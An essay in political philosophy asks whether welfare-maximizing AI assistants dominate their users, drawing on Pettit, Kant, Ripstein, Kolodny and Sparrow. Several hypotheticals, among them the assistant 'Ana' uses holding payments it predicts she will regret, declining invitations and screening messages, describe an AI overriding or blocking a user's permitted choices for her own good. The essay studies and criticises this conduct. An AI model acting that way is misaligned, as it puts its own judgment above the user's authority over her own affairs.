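# The Benevolent Master Objection: Republican Freedom and Welfare-Maximizing AI Assistants

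## What is republican freedom, and what does the kindly master show?

The benevolent master objection applies the republican conception of freedom, an idea from political philosophy, to AI assistants. On this conception, a person is unfree whenever somebody else holds unchecked power over their choices, even if the holder is kind and never uses the power. Some AI researchers now want to build assistants that work out what is good for their users and then promote it. According to the objection, people who depend on a powerful assistant like this would be like slaves with a kindly master, unfree even if they lived very comfortably.

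"Republican" here refers to the Roman republic, not the American party, and to later writers who took up Rome's idea of liberty, among them Machiavelli, James Harrington in seventeenth-century England and several founders of the United States. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived the idea in the late twentieth century, and much of the present debate starts from Pettit's version. In Rome a slave (*servus*) depended on the will of a master (*dominus*), and the Romans called this relationship *dominatio*. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, contrasts the slave with the free person, the *liber*, who could choose as they wished in a standard range of matters, protected by law and regardless of what anyone else wanted.

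### Non-interference and the kindly master

Republicans developed their view in opposition to Isaiah Berlin, whose lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty" set the terms of the modern discussion. Berlin distinguished negative liberty, which people have to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices, from positive liberty, which they have to the extent that they master themselves. A gambler who wishes he had no desire to gamble, and gambles anyway, lacks positive liberty although nobody forces him to the table. Berlin distrusted the positive conception because people can use it to excuse coercion. Somebody could drag the gambler out of the casino and claim to have set him free because this is what he "really" wants. Berlin accepted that coercion may sometimes benefit a person, but he would not call it freedom.

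Republicans share that distrust. On their view, a person can be free without achieving self-mastery. Like Berlin, they define freedom as the absence of something, but they disagree with him about what must be absent, mainly because of the case of the kindly master.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives a standard version of the kindly master example. A master has a legal right to treat the people he enslaves more or less as he pleases, and could whip them on a whim. This master means well and mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is non-interference, these people have a good measure of it, and more than the people a cruel man enslaves down the road. Republicans reject both conclusions. They agree that life under the well-meaning master is better but deny that it is freer, because the laws and customs that let a master do as he likes are the same in both places. Frederick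 Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

In a second example, an imperial government has full authority over a colony but, out of indifference, uses little of it. The colonists revolt, win, and set up their own government, which passes more laws than the empire did. On Berlin's conception, they are now less free. In 1769, Joseph Priestley made the republican point about the lightly governed American colonies. He argued that if the people of England could compel the colonists to pay one penny, they could by the same power compel them to pay their last.

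Slavery is an extreme case, and it involves sale, violence and the loss of any legal standing as well as unchecked power. A reader might agree that a kindly master's slaves are unfree and still wonder which of these features makes them so. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) offers two cases closer to ordinary life: a husband whose society gives him, by law or culture, powers that his wife lacks, and an employer whom the law allows to fire staff at will. Both men may be generous, and either may even wish he did not have the power. But the wife and the employee can choose as they like only as long as the man with power over them remains well disposed. In his 2026 paper, Pettit imagines that the employer lets staff say what they please at election time, though he could dismiss them for it. In Pettit's terms, the staff then have latitude but lack liberty. These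 cases isolate the power better than slavery does, but the intuition that the person is unfree is weaker, since many people with an indulgent boss would not describe themselves as unfree.

### What domination consists of

Republicans say that the slave, the wife and the employee suffer domination, which means that another agent has unchecked power to interfere in their choices, whether or not the agent uses it. Freedom for them is non-domination, where no one holds such power over you. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (Gädeke 2020) uses the definition from Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism*, which says that one agent dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere "on an arbitrary basis" in some of the choices open to the other.

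The capacity to interfere has to be real and more or less ready for use. A man who owns a gun but has left it at home does not dominate the people he passes in the park. The dominator must also know that he has the capacity. Pettit still holds this view in 2026, reasoning that someone unaware of having the means to interfere is strictly unable to interfere. The victim does not need to know about the capacity. A person who learns years later that somebody could have interfered in their life at will was less than fully free at the time.

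Gädeke thinks that even this is too loose, and gives the example of an armed mugger in a park. If he dominates everyone he could shoot, domination seems to be everywhere. If he dominates only the person he points the gun at, domination is again no different from interference. She therefore reserves the word for power that laws, norms and practices sustain over time, such as the power of slaveholders and of husbands in traditional marriage. Pettit counts the mugger as a dominator but accepts the distinction between a passing opportunity and a lasting asymmetry. The dispute does not affect the case of the kindly master, whose power is lasting on any account.

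"Arbitrary" is the most misunderstood word in the definition. Pettit uses it descriptively, for power that its holder can use or withhold at will, and in later work he prefers "uncontrolled". Such power need not be wicked or random, and a slave who can predict the master's every mood is still exposed to it. Republicans disagree about what counts as a check on such power, for instance whether public rules are enough or whether the people affected must themselves be in control.

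The last part of the definition limits domination to particular choices, and the phrase "to the extent" makes it a matter of degree. An employer may have great power over what an employee says in public and none over where she worships. The power may also be easy or hard for its holder to use, and the penalties it can impose may be heavy or slight.

Pettit recognises four ways of interfering in a choice:

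- Removing an option. A landlord changes the locks and the tenant can no longer go home. Control of an agenda can have the same effect, as when a committee chair never lets a proposal come to a vote.
- Replacing an option. A manager announces that anyone who talks to the press will lose a month's pay. Staff can still talk to the press and lose the money, but Pettit treats this as a different option, since the cost matters to them.
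- Misrepresenting an option. A salesman tells a customer that the cheaper washing machine is out of stock when there are three in the back. Manipulating how someone sees an option counts too, even without a lie.
- Credibly threatening to do any of these. A man tells his elderly father that he will take away the car keys if the father goes on seeing a certain friend.

A reward that the person can refuse does not reduce their freedom, because it adds an option and leaves the old ones in place. On Pettit's account, a benefit that nobody can refuse does reduce freedom, however welcome it may be. He says explicitly in his 2024 chapter that good motives make no difference. A hindrance takes away freedom even if it is morally right, and even if the person hindered is glad of it. But a hindrance does not count as one if the person controls it.

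### Adapting and ingratiating

The kindly master case appeals to intuition, but Pettit also has an argument, which begins with something Berlin believed. Thomas Hobbes had held that a person is free as long as nothing stops them from doing what they want. Berlin saw that this makes freedom too easy to achieve. On Hobbes's view, a prisoner who longs to get out is unfree, but he could become free without leaving his cell by teaching himself to prefer prison life. Berlin concluded that a choice is free only if every door is open, including the doors the person doesn't want to go through.

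Pettit accepts this and adds a doorkeeper. Suppose all the doors are open, but someone beside them can shut any of them at his discretion. This meets Berlin's test, since nobody has interfered, but whoever walks through does so because the doorkeeper lets them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses the example of a slave who, over the years, comes to understand his master's temper, learns to stay on his good side, and suffers less and less interference. If freedom is non-interference, his skill at pleasing his master has made him freer. His case closely resembles that of the prisoner, who changed his own wishes but remained locked in. The slave has changed his master's wishes, but the master still has the same rights over him. If people cannot free themselves by adapting to their situation, it is hard to see how they could do so by ingratiating themselves with whoever controls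 it.

A defender of Berlin can answer that the prisoner faces a locked door, while the slave of an indulgent master does not. The parallel holds only if the master's discretion is already a kind of hindrance, which is the point in dispute. Pettit accepts that Berlin's theory is a perfectly recognisable theory of freedom, but argues that the republican theory describes something more demanding and more worth caring about when designing institutions. His argument is therefore most persuasive to readers who already want a freedom that does not depend on charming the master.

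Pettit concludes from the two cases that freedom must be robust, meaning that a free choice must stay open even if others came to want to block it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) calls this perhaps the central insight of the republican revival. Other people must leave us alone as things are, and something must also protect us in situations, however unlikely, in which they would very much like to interfere. Without that protection, as Gädeke explains with a phrase adapted from Pettit, a person has each option only provided it is to somebody else's taste.

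Robustness also affects what counts as a remedy. The old advice books for rulers known as "mirrors for princes" were meant to make the ruler a better man. Republicans want to make him less of a master, either by curbing his power or by making his subjects less dependent on him. They do not promise that this will make the subjects happier. A slave gains freedom when his kindly master loses some of his legal rights over him, even if nothing else in the slave's life improves.

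### Which choices, and whose power

Nobody can have robust protection in every choice they might make, so Pettit limits the demand to the basic liberties. These are the choices that matter for living well in a society and that should be equally secure for every citizen. His examples include freedom of thought, religion, speech, association and movement, as well as changing one's job and owning and trading under accepted rules. Everyone must be able to exercise a basic liberty at the same time, so driving on whichever side of the road one likes does not qualify. The liberty must also keep its appeal when many people exercise it. Nobody would enjoy being free to address a meeting at any moment if everyone else were talking too, so societies need rules of order.

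By Pettit's rough measure, people have enough security in these choices when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. That security need not be absolute, and social norms or the prospect of losing others' esteem may sometimes restrain the powerful well enough without a law.

The list of basic liberties changes with culture and technology, and Pettit remarks that a Roman's would look very different from ours. In the 2026 paper he includes managing one's own affairs, communicating with others, accessing material resources and entering into contracts. People use AI assistants for everyday matters like these.

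Roman republicans distinguished two sources of domination. *Dominium* was the power of private parties, such as a master over a slave, and *imperium* was the power of the state. Republicans look to the state to protect citizens against *dominium*, through employment or marriage law for example, but a state strong enough to do this is strong enough to dominate everybody. Pettit answers that citizens must share control of the state. AI assistants mostly come from private companies, and Pettit allows that a corporate body can dominate as an individual can, so assistants primarily raise the question of *dominium*. A government that ran an assistant for its citizens would also raise the question of *imperium*.

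The literature on republican freedom already discusses software in a much less kindly role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions warehouse and delivery workers managed by algorithms that assign their workloads and can cut their hours or dismiss them, typically with no way for the workers to contest these decisions.

### The welfare-maximizing assistant

A welfare-maximizing assistant is an AI assistant that estimates what is good for its user and chooses its advice and actions to promote it. Its developer is the company that trains it, sets its rules and can change or withdraw it. The assistant is idealised, like the kindly master, so it has no hidden commercial purpose or ill will and is good at its job. These assumptions let us judge the power itself, apart from any bad motives or incompetence.

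How much power an assistant has over its user depends on which of three roles it plays. As an adviser, it answers questions and makes recommendations, and the user decides whether to act on them. For example, a user might ask which of two pension plans to join, read the reply and fill in the form herself. The adviser cannot stop her from joining either plan, but it has a large influence on what she believes about them, so it could interfere with her choice mainly by misrepresenting the plans.

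An assistant can also act as an agent on the user's accounts. With her passwords or permissions, it sends messages, books appointments, moves money between accounts and cancels subscriptions in her name. It can also leave these things undone without telling her. She may learn which of two pension plans she is in only when the confirmation arrives.

An assistant acts as a gatekeeper when it controls the user's access to something she wants. It may decide which calls and emails reach her, or whether a payment above a certain sum goes ahead. This is nearly a literal case of Pettit's doorkeeper. A gatekeeper designed to promote her welfare might hold back a message from a former partner or delay a large purchase until the next morning, and she might thank it for doing so.

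One product can play all three roles in one afternoon, and users may not notice when it switches. The roles differ in what would have to go wrong, or merely change, for the user to lose an option. She can ignore a bad adviser's advice, but a gatekeeper can close off an option without asking her.

### Flourishing as a design goal

Some AI researchers now propose that AI systems should aim at the user's welfare. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), published in May 2026 by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Oxford, Stanford and several other institutions, makes the case at length. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. The paper argues that most of this work has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology concentrated on illness for most of the twentieth century. A system can pass every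 safety test and still flatter its users or waste their time. The paper proposes a second research programme, alongside the work on safety, with human flourishing as a technical target.

Laukkonen and colleagues base part of their argument on how developers now train models. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the training favours the ones they prefer. But people may prefer flattery to the truth, or a quick answer to real understanding, so an assistant that serves preferences will sometimes fail to serve well-being. Laukkonen and colleagues want assistants to be able to tell the two apart. They propose adding measures of flourishing to the tests that developers use, choosing training data to promote flourishing, and giving assistants enough memory to support a user over time. They do not settle on one theory of the good life,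 but want a system that can balance four families of theory, based on pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, a list of objective goods and the exercise of virtue.

They model the relationship on the one between a client and a professional, such as a doctor or a lawyer, and call the arrangement "scaffolded autonomy". The client wants to benefit from the professional's better knowledge and judgement, not simply to have instructions carried out, but still makes the final choice.

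They recognise the danger of paternalism. A system built to promote flourishing could carry hidden assumptions about how people should live, push everyone towards the same few values and justify the pushing as kindness. They would therefore let users and communities choose the goals. Some people may want an assistant that just follows instructions, while others may choose one that holds them to their own long-term aims or to an ethical code. The authors call it "consented guidance" when users authorise a system to bring their actions into line with their higher goals, and "technocratic imposition" when somebody else defines or enforces those goals for them. They also want "polycentric" governance, in which many legitimate bodies share oversight and no single institution decides what counts as a good life. They use the republican term itself when they list non-domination among the aims of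 a method that takes a model's guiding principles from public deliberation.

The paper is a research agenda, and its authors say they do not have a full solution. Their affiliations show that people at the leading laboratories take the goal seriously, but do not commit those companies to it. Their proposed safeguards mainly address who chooses the assistant's goals. A user who has chosen those goals freely may still depend on a developer that can alter or withdraw the assistant, and on that developer's willingness to keep offering her the choice.

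## How does the objection apply to an assistant that only does its user good?

As premises and a conclusion, the benevolent master objection looks like this:

1. A powerful welfare-maximizing assistant has the capacity to interfere in some of its user's choices.
2. It can use or withhold that capacity at will, because the user has no effective check on it.
3. Some of the choices are basic liberties, such as managing one's own affairs.
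4. Whoever has unchecked power to interfere in a person's basic liberties dominates that person, even if they mean well and never use the power.
5. A person whom another agent dominates is to that extent unfree.
6. Therefore the assistant's user is to that extent unfree, even if it never does her anything but good.

Premises 1 to 3 are claims about assistants, and they may be true of some products and false of others. Premises 4 and 5 state the republican theory of freedom, so a follower of Berlin will reject them whatever assistants are like.

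Premise 1 concerns power that the assistant already has. In his 2026 paper, Pettit distinguishes such power from the mere possibility of somebody gaining the means to interfere, which he does not count as domination. He is answering the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who argues that republicans must find domination everywhere, since any group of people might band together against anyone. By Pettit's standard, an assistant with no access to a user's bank account has no power to block her payments, even if its developer plans to add that access next year.

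Premise 1 also assumes that the assistant is an agent. Pettit defines an agent fairly broadly, as a system that can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. An assistant that rebooks a trip after an airline cancels the flight probably qualifies. A reader who doubts this can replace "the assistant" with "the developer" in the premise.

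Premise 2 requires that the user cannot stop the assistant when she disagrees with it. The premise is false of a product that asks for her approval at every step, but harder to judge for an assistant whose training reliably makes it follow her interests, because some republicans might count the training as a check.

Premise 3 excludes trivial powers, such as an assistant's power to pick the music for a dinner party, which nobody needs protection from. Pettit says that people may not need protection even in their basic liberties if others could impose only trivial penalties.

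Premise 4 has to hold for helpers as well as masters, and Pettit's 2026 paper gives an example of a helper. A local council hires life-savers to watch over a beach and rescue swimmers in trouble. If the life-savers also had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim on their watch, they would dominate the beachgoers, even if they let everyone swim all summer.

### Sparrow's friendly superintelligence

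In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the argument to a superintelligence, an AI much more intelligent than any human. Some people hope that its makers could design it to be friendly. Marvin Minsky, an early AI researcher, remarked that if we are lucky it might "decide to keep us as pets", and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, has said that we want this. Sparrow thinks it would be a disaster for human freedom.

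Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, reconstructs Sparrow's reasoning as follows. We should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us, because it could interfere arbitrarily in our choices. We should therefore not want one to exist. This conclusion is stronger than the claim that an assistant's user is unfree, because it also concerns what we should want.

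Sparrow argues that the objection applies even to a friendly AI that would only ever act in our interests, because a benevolent dictator who interferes in people's lives only for their own good "is still a dictator". Even if the AI judged our interests better than we do, that would give us no control over what it did. Luck finds the same point in Pettit's discussion of paternalism. Someone who discounts your view of your interests and acts on their own view interferes according to their will, not yours.

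Sparrow doubts that people would be free even if the AI asked them what they wanted and carried it out. He compares this arrangement to a government. A government must listen to its citizens, but for them to be free they must also be able to stop it when it fails to convince them, and in the last resort to overthrow it. He doubts that people could overthrow a superintelligence, so they would depend on its continuing willingness to listen. He also doubts that engineers could hardwire its benevolence, and thinks nobody could look such a machine in the eye as an equal.

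### Luck's parallel with God

Luck replies by making the same argument against God. He borrows a minimal conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free from Richard Swinburne, a philosopher of religion. Swinburne argues that perfect goodness follows from these properties, since such a being knows which action is best and has no irrational impulse to do anything else. This God may never have intervened in the world. The parallel requires only that God could intervene and has at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the friendly AI.

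Sparrow's answers about the benevolent dictator also apply to God. Like the dictator, God would interfere only for good reasons, and people could not remove God from power if they disagreed with a decision, even if God consulted them first. Anyone whom Sparrow persuades should therefore also hope that God does not exist. Luck presents this as a problem for "pro-theists", people who want there to be a God whether or not they believe in one. They must reject at least one of Sparrow's premises. He adds the case of an alien civilisation powerful enough to interfere with us but so benevolent that it would do so only when it was right. Hoping that no such civilisation exists seems suspect to him.

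The parallel doesn't refute Sparrow for a reader who has no wish for God to exist, or who would give up that wish on reflection. It also doesn't answer the charge of unfreedom, since Luck accepts that the friendly AI would dominate us, as God would. He instead replaces the premise that we should want to be free with the milder claim that we should want only as much freedom as is compatible with rightful domination.

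But the same argument implies that people living under a perfectly good God would be unfree, which many religious readers will find absurd. A republican can accept this and add that such a life might still be worth having. Pettit allows in his 2024 chapter that non-domination need not be the only value in ethics or politics. To conclude that we should not want the AI because it would dominate us, Sparrow needs the further premise that nothing it could give us would make up for the loss. The objection about assistants doesn't need that premise, because it concludes only that the user is unfree.

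The republican complaint is also more useful against an assistant than it would be against God, even if it is equally true of both. People decide whether to build an AI and what to let it do, whereas nobody can limit God's power. According to Pettit's 2026 paper, a complaint about injustice needs someone to receive it, though this may only be a bystander who could put things right, as the state often is. A user can complain about an assistant's power to its developer or her legislature.

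### From a superintelligence to a consumer assistant

An ordinary consumer assistant cannot overpower anyone. It has only the access that the user, her bank and other companies give it, which they can withdraw. The developer can also switch it off, and the user may be able to. Sparrow's point about overthrowing the government therefore doesn't apply, since a user can usually stop using an assistant far more easily than citizens can overthrow a government.

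Assistants currently have little direct power over money. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a personal finance feature that reads a user's balances, transactions and debts. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to manage your money and bank accounts*, the feature cannot make transactions, and users can disconnect their accounts. Anthropic launched a similar tool in the United States in November, and Exame's *Claude Personal Finance* (2026) reports that it also only reads data. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that four large American financial firms refuse to let outside agents move customers' money: JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab.

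OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, also from November, does let agents buy things, but the user must approve every purchase with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan (Engadget, *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT*, 2026). This gives the user a veto over the assistant's purchases.

Companies are planning to ask users for fewer approvals. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes how agents could eventually pay without a manual checkout each time, within spending caps and approval rules that the user sets. Demand for more independent agents seems limited. PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Money Prompt* found in surveys of American consumers between July and September 2026 that 16% were interested in letting AI manage their money directly, down from 20% the previous autumn.

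Although a consumer assistant is much weaker than a superintelligence, the objection can still apply to it. Pettit's employer cannot lock anybody up, but he has power over his staff because they need the job. An assistant could have the same kind of power if its user had to go through it to get something she needed. Maas, in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, argues that some seemingly innocent AI systems already dominate the citizens of digital societies, because citizens' basic liberties increasingly depend on these systems. *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), a commentary on personalised AI advisers, also emphasises their power over users and proposes the priority of non-domination as a constraint on their design.

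*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) is more cautious about the related charge of coercion. It argues that the people who decide how to align an AI can coerce its users indirectly, through the limits they build into it, but that whether they do so depends partly on background conditions. One condition that matters for domination is whether the user has another way to do what the assistant won't let her do. Without a superintelligence, then, the objection has to be assessed choice by choice, according to what the user could still do if the assistant blocked her.

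### Ana and her 200 payments

Suppose Ana has an assistant that manages her payments, calendar and medication. It is well informed and aims only at her welfare. All her electronic payments go through it, and under the terms she accepted, it may hold any payment it predicts she will regret. Only the assistant can release a held payment. Ana could give up the assistant and go back to paying by hand, but not in time to make that payment. In one year she makes 200 payments, and the assistant holds none.

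Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* discusses the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's proposal for a "Choice Engine", a system that predicts what its user will regret and steers her accordingly. The Choice Engine leaves every option technically available, whereas Ana's assistant can also take one away, at least for a time.

Some of Ana's options depend on the assistant's discretion and others do not:

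| | What the assistant does | Options that depend on its discretion | Options that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Sends each payment she orders, or holds it | Paying a particular person a particular sum electronically on the day she chooses | Not paying; spending the cash in her purse |
| Calendar | Receives invitations; books and moves appointments | Answering an invitation that it could keep from her; keeping a time that it could change | Phoning a friend to arrange something herself |
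| Medication | Orders repeat prescriptions; reminds her when a dose is due | Having the next packet on time; relying on the reminder | Taking or refusing the tablets in her cupboard; ringing the pharmacy |

The terms allow the assistant to hold back payments, but not invitations or prescriptions. It could still fail to pass on an invitation or order a prescription, and Ana might not notice for a while. If a software fault caused this, it would be bad luck, not domination. Once she noticed, she could usually deal with the problem by telephone, which she can't do with a held payment.

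The assistant's power over payments also reaches further than it seems, because so many other choices cost money. In his 2024 chapter, Pettit describes more specific freedoms as "downstream" from basic ones, as the freedom to convey a particular message is downstream from the freedom to communicate. Ana's freedom to join a union, support a political party or move to another city doesn't depend only on money, but doing any of these usually requires a payment. The assistant could hold her donation to a party if it predicted that she would regret it, even if it had no political aims.

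The assistant's power also extends beyond the 200 payments Ana made. In March, she considered putting down a deposit on a motorcycle and decided against it. That option counts towards her freedom too, and whether she could have paid the deposit that day depended on a prediction the assistant never had to make.

If freedom is non-interference, Ana was completely free in making her payments that year. A republican would say that all 200 went through with the assistant's permission, even though she never had to ask for it. She can't tell from those payments how much risk of regret the assistant would tolerate, so she can't infer that it would let her make a more reckless purchase.

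Premises 1 and 3 are true of Ana's assistant, because it can stop her payments and managing her own affairs is a basic liberty. Its power is also lasting and easy to use. The harm it could do depends on the payment. If it held her takeaway order until the morning, she would miss a dinner. If it held her rent, she might face a late fee, and in Pettit's terms the assistant would have replaced the option of paying on time with a different and worse one. Ana is much freer than a slave or a superintelligence's pet, but if premise 2 is also true, she lacks republican freedom in her payments. Premise 2 is less certain, because the terms let the assistant hold only payments she will regret. But the assistant itself predicts which payments those are, and Ana cannot overrule it.

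## How does the objection differ from the Kantian charge of disrespect?

Many people who have never heard of republican freedom would still object to Ana's assistant. If it held one of her payments because it predicted that she would regret making it, they would complain that it had treated an adult like a child. This complaint owes much to Immanuel Kant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*, Kant built his moral theory on the value of humanity, meaning a rational being's capacity to govern itself morally and to set its own ends. We owe respect to everyone with that capacity.

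The Kantian charge is that an assistant wrongs a person when it bypasses or overrides her reasoning for her own good. It would bypass Ana's reasoning if it declined an invitation before she saw it because it thought she needed an early night. It would override her reasoning if it refused to send a payment she had ordered. Even if it were right about what was good for her on both occasions, on the Kantian view it would wrong her by taking over decisions that were hers to make. This wrong differs from the one Kant is best known for forbidding, treating people merely as means to our own ends, because an assistant that aims only at Ana's welfare isn't using her for anything.

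### Acts and powers

Kantians can find the disrespect in what the assistant does, in its reason for doing it or in the attitude behind it. Suppose it holds two of Ana's payments overnight, one to check whether the recipient is under sanctions and the other because it doubts that she has thought the purchase through. A Kantian will object only to the second delay, because it rests on a low opinion of her judgement. A republican asks whether the assistant could send or hold the payments at will. If it could, its reasons make no difference, and Ana was just as exposed to its power on nights when it held nothing.

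An assistant may not have attitudes. If it doesn't, a Kantian who locates the disrespect in an attitude would have to direct the charge at the people who designed the assistant to act on its own predictions rather than its user's decisions. The republican charge of domination requires an agent with power over somebody, but that agent doesn't have to look down on anyone.

The two complaints agree about some cases and disagree about others:

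| Case | Kantian charge | Republican objection |
|---|---|---|
| **A correct override without consent.** The assistant holds a deposit on a motorcycle. Its user never agreed to such holds, but she would indeed have regretted the purchase. | Disrespectful. The assistant put its judgement in place of hers, and being right doesn't excuse that. | Unfree. She had no check on the assistant's power to hold the deposit, and was already exposed to that power before it acted. |
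| **A power never used.** The assistant can hold any payment at will, and in a whole year it holds none. | Not disrespectful. It has neither bypassed nor overridden her reasoning. | Unfree. Every payment went through because the assistant let it. |
| **An override the user controls.** The user tells the assistant to hold large purchases overnight, and can cancel the instruction at a day's notice. It holds one. | Not disrespectful. The assistant is carrying out her own decision. | Not dominated. The assistant interferes, but she controls the interference. |
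| **A disrespectful adviser with no power.** A chatbot tells a retired accountant that pensions are too complicated for her and that she should just take plan B. She can ignore it, and would spot any mistake. | Disrespectful. The chatbot treats her as unable to weigh the reasons for herself. | Not dominated. It cannot stop her from choosing either plan or mislead her about them. |

Both complaints condemn an override even when it is correct. Republicans regard such an override as a clear case of domination, and in *On the People's Terms* (2012) Pettit counts paternalist intervention as an exemplar of it.

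The override that the user controls resembles another of Pettit's examples. A man gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and asks him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If the man asks for the key that evening and the friend refuses, the friend interferes with his choice but doesn't dominate him, because the friend is following instructions that the man can change. If nothing but the friend's goodwill limited what he did with the key, he would dominate the man, even if he kept it for the man's benefit.

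The last case has to involve an accountant because most users couldn't catch a chatbot's mistakes about pensions. If a user believes an adviser, it can misrepresent her options to her, which Pettit counts as a form of interference. Advisers that are both disrespectful and powerless are therefore probably rarer than the table suggests.

The two complaints also call for different remedies. Suppose a developer retrains its assistant to explain its worries about a payment and then send the money if the user still wants it sent. That would answer most of the Kantian complaint. But if the assistant could still hold payments at will, some republicans would say the user is as dominated as before, because they would count only her own control as a check.

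### Kant on benevolent rulers

Kant's political writings make the contrast less clear. In his 1793 essay *Theory and Practice*, Kant imagined a government founded on benevolence, whose ruler treats the people as a father treats his children. They would have to accept the ruler's idea of what should make them happy, and could only hope he was kind enough to want them to be happy. Kant called this "the greatest conceivable despotism".

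This passage contains both complaints. A ruler who decides how adults should be happy treats them as immature, which is the charge of disrespect. But his subjects also depend on his continued kindness, and republicans object to that dependence. Kant is condemning a constitution that gives the ruler this power before he has made anybody do anything. According to the Kant Lexicon's *Despotism*, people under such a government lose their civic freedom because they could not have consented to laws that treat them as immature dependents.

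Kant also thought that no contract could make a person cease to be "his own master" and become like a domestic animal, for others to use as they like, even if they promise not to maim or kill him. Minsky's hope that a superintelligence might keep us as pets comes close to what Kant ruled out.

Yet the same essay accepts much private dependence. Kant thought that equality before the law was compatible with the poor depending on the will of the rich, and with wives having to obey their husbands. He expected the law to govern these relationships, so that even a prince's humblest servant could enforce rights against him. But he also held that domestic servants, shop assistants and barbers were not their own masters, and concluded that they should not vote. Pettit, who also starts from the dependence of workers on employers, concludes that the law should curb the employers' power. This difference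 matters for AI assistants because private companies make most of them, and Kant's attack on paternal government doesn't automatically extend to companies.

### Ripstein on independence

In his *Doctrine of Right* (1797), Kant gave every human being one innate right, to "independence from being constrained by another's choice", as far as everyone else can have the same. Arthur Ripstein based a political theory on this right in *Force and Freedom* (2009). Valentini explains in *Kant, Ripstein, and the Circle of Freedom* that a person is independent in this sense if nobody else gets to decide what purposes she pursues with her own means.

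Ripstein's examples show that independence is different from being well off. When Sam opens a shop next to John's and takes his customers by charging less, John is much worse off but is still his own master. The kindly master's slave may live comfortably, but he is not his own master because his decisions always need the master's authorisation.

On this reading, a Kantian can also object to a power that nobody has used, which changes the table's verdict on that case. Ripstein's Kant thinks it wrongful for one person's freedom to be subject to another's choice, even if everyone has the best intentions. Zanitelli, a critic of Ripstein, calls his basic principle "freedom as independence or non-domination".

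Kant therefore supplies two complaints, one about disrespect, which differs from the republican objection, and one about dependence, which is nearly the same as it. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, explains that Ripstein separates Kant's legal duties from his moral ones, which helps to distinguish the two complaints. Both still draw on the same idea, because Kant based his theory of law on the respect due to humanity.

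Ripstein's independence differs from Pettit's non-domination mainly in its reliance on rights. Valentini argues that this makes Ripstein's theory circular. The right to freedom is supposed to be the source of all other rights. It is a right to use one's own means for one's own purposes, but "one's own" has to mean the means and purposes that one has a right to, so we need to know people's rights before we can say whether they are free. It also follows that a just prison sentence takes away none of a criminal's freedom, which Valentini finds deeply counter-intuitive. Pettit tries to avoid the problem by using "arbitrary" descriptively. For example, we can find out whether an employer can dismiss people at will by looking at the law and the workplace, without first deciding what he has a right to do.

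In Ana's case, the two theories may disagree about the terms she accepted. A follower of Ripstein could say that, if her agreement was valid, nobody is using her money for a purpose she hasn't consented to. Kant's ban on contracts that end a person's self-mastery would stop her from signing away all her rights, but probably not from granting a limited power over payments. For Pettit, her consent doesn't settle the matter, because what counts is the power the assistant has once she accepts. In Pettit's 2026 paper, one purpose of welfare laws is to stop others from exploiting people in need by getting them to accept contracts that are likely to leave them dominated.

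Respect also has a place in Pettit's theory. McBride (2015), in *Freedom as non-domination*, points out that Pettit's free citizens, who can look each other in the eye and don't have to "bow or scrape", resemble Kant's community of equals. Pettit now also says that a policy is acceptable only if it treats everyone as an equal. McBride thinks the political philosopher Charles Larmore may be right that respect for persons is the foundation of the theory. If he is, republicans and Kantians share that foundation, but they would still examine different things in Ana's case, since a republican can find domination there without finding that anybody has insulted her.

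### Kolodny on inferiority

Niko Kolodny gives a different account of what is wrong with the kindly master. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that everyone has a claim against being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy, which he calls subordination. Pettit devotes his 2026 paper to comparing subordination with domination. Being in somebody's power is one way to become their inferior, but a person can also be inferior to someone who has more power over third parties or who receives more regard for no good reason.

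Subordination arises when the stronger party uses his power or welcomes it, or when the weaker party submits, for example by feeling grateful that he leaves her alone. It holds only between natural persons who have a genuine relationship. Kolodny thinks it would be "a kind of category mistake" to rank an individual below a collective body. Subordination is less bad, or not bad at all, if it is brief, limited in scope or easy to escape.

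If Kolodny is right about the kindly master, the objection to assistants is much weaker. Suppose a human bookkeeper does the assistant's job and may hold any payment he thinks Ana will regret. She catches herself thanking him whenever her rent goes through. By Kolodny's criteria she is probably his subordinate, although his power is limited to her payments and she can eventually leave him. An assistant with the same power might make her feel just as grateful, but she can't be its subordinate because it isn't a person. For Pettit, the two cases are alike as long as the assistant counts as an agent, because in both of them Ana's payments depend on a will other than her own.

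Kolodny can bring people back into such cases. He says that a state cannot subordinate its citizens, but that it consists of other people, and citizens may complain of being inferior to them. Someone could similarly say that Ana is subordinate to the executives of the company that made her assistant. This complaint seems weak, because she has never dealt with them and has no relationship with them in Kolodny's sense.

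Pettit answers Kolodny partly by disputing what "mastery" and "servitude" mean. Kolodny thinks they imply inferiority to another person. Pettit replies that a master is someone with power over others, who usually ranks above them because of that power. He accepts that the ideals of non-domination and non-subordination draw on the same examples, such as slavery and caste. But these are wrong for many reasons at once, and he concludes that domination and subordination are separate complaints.

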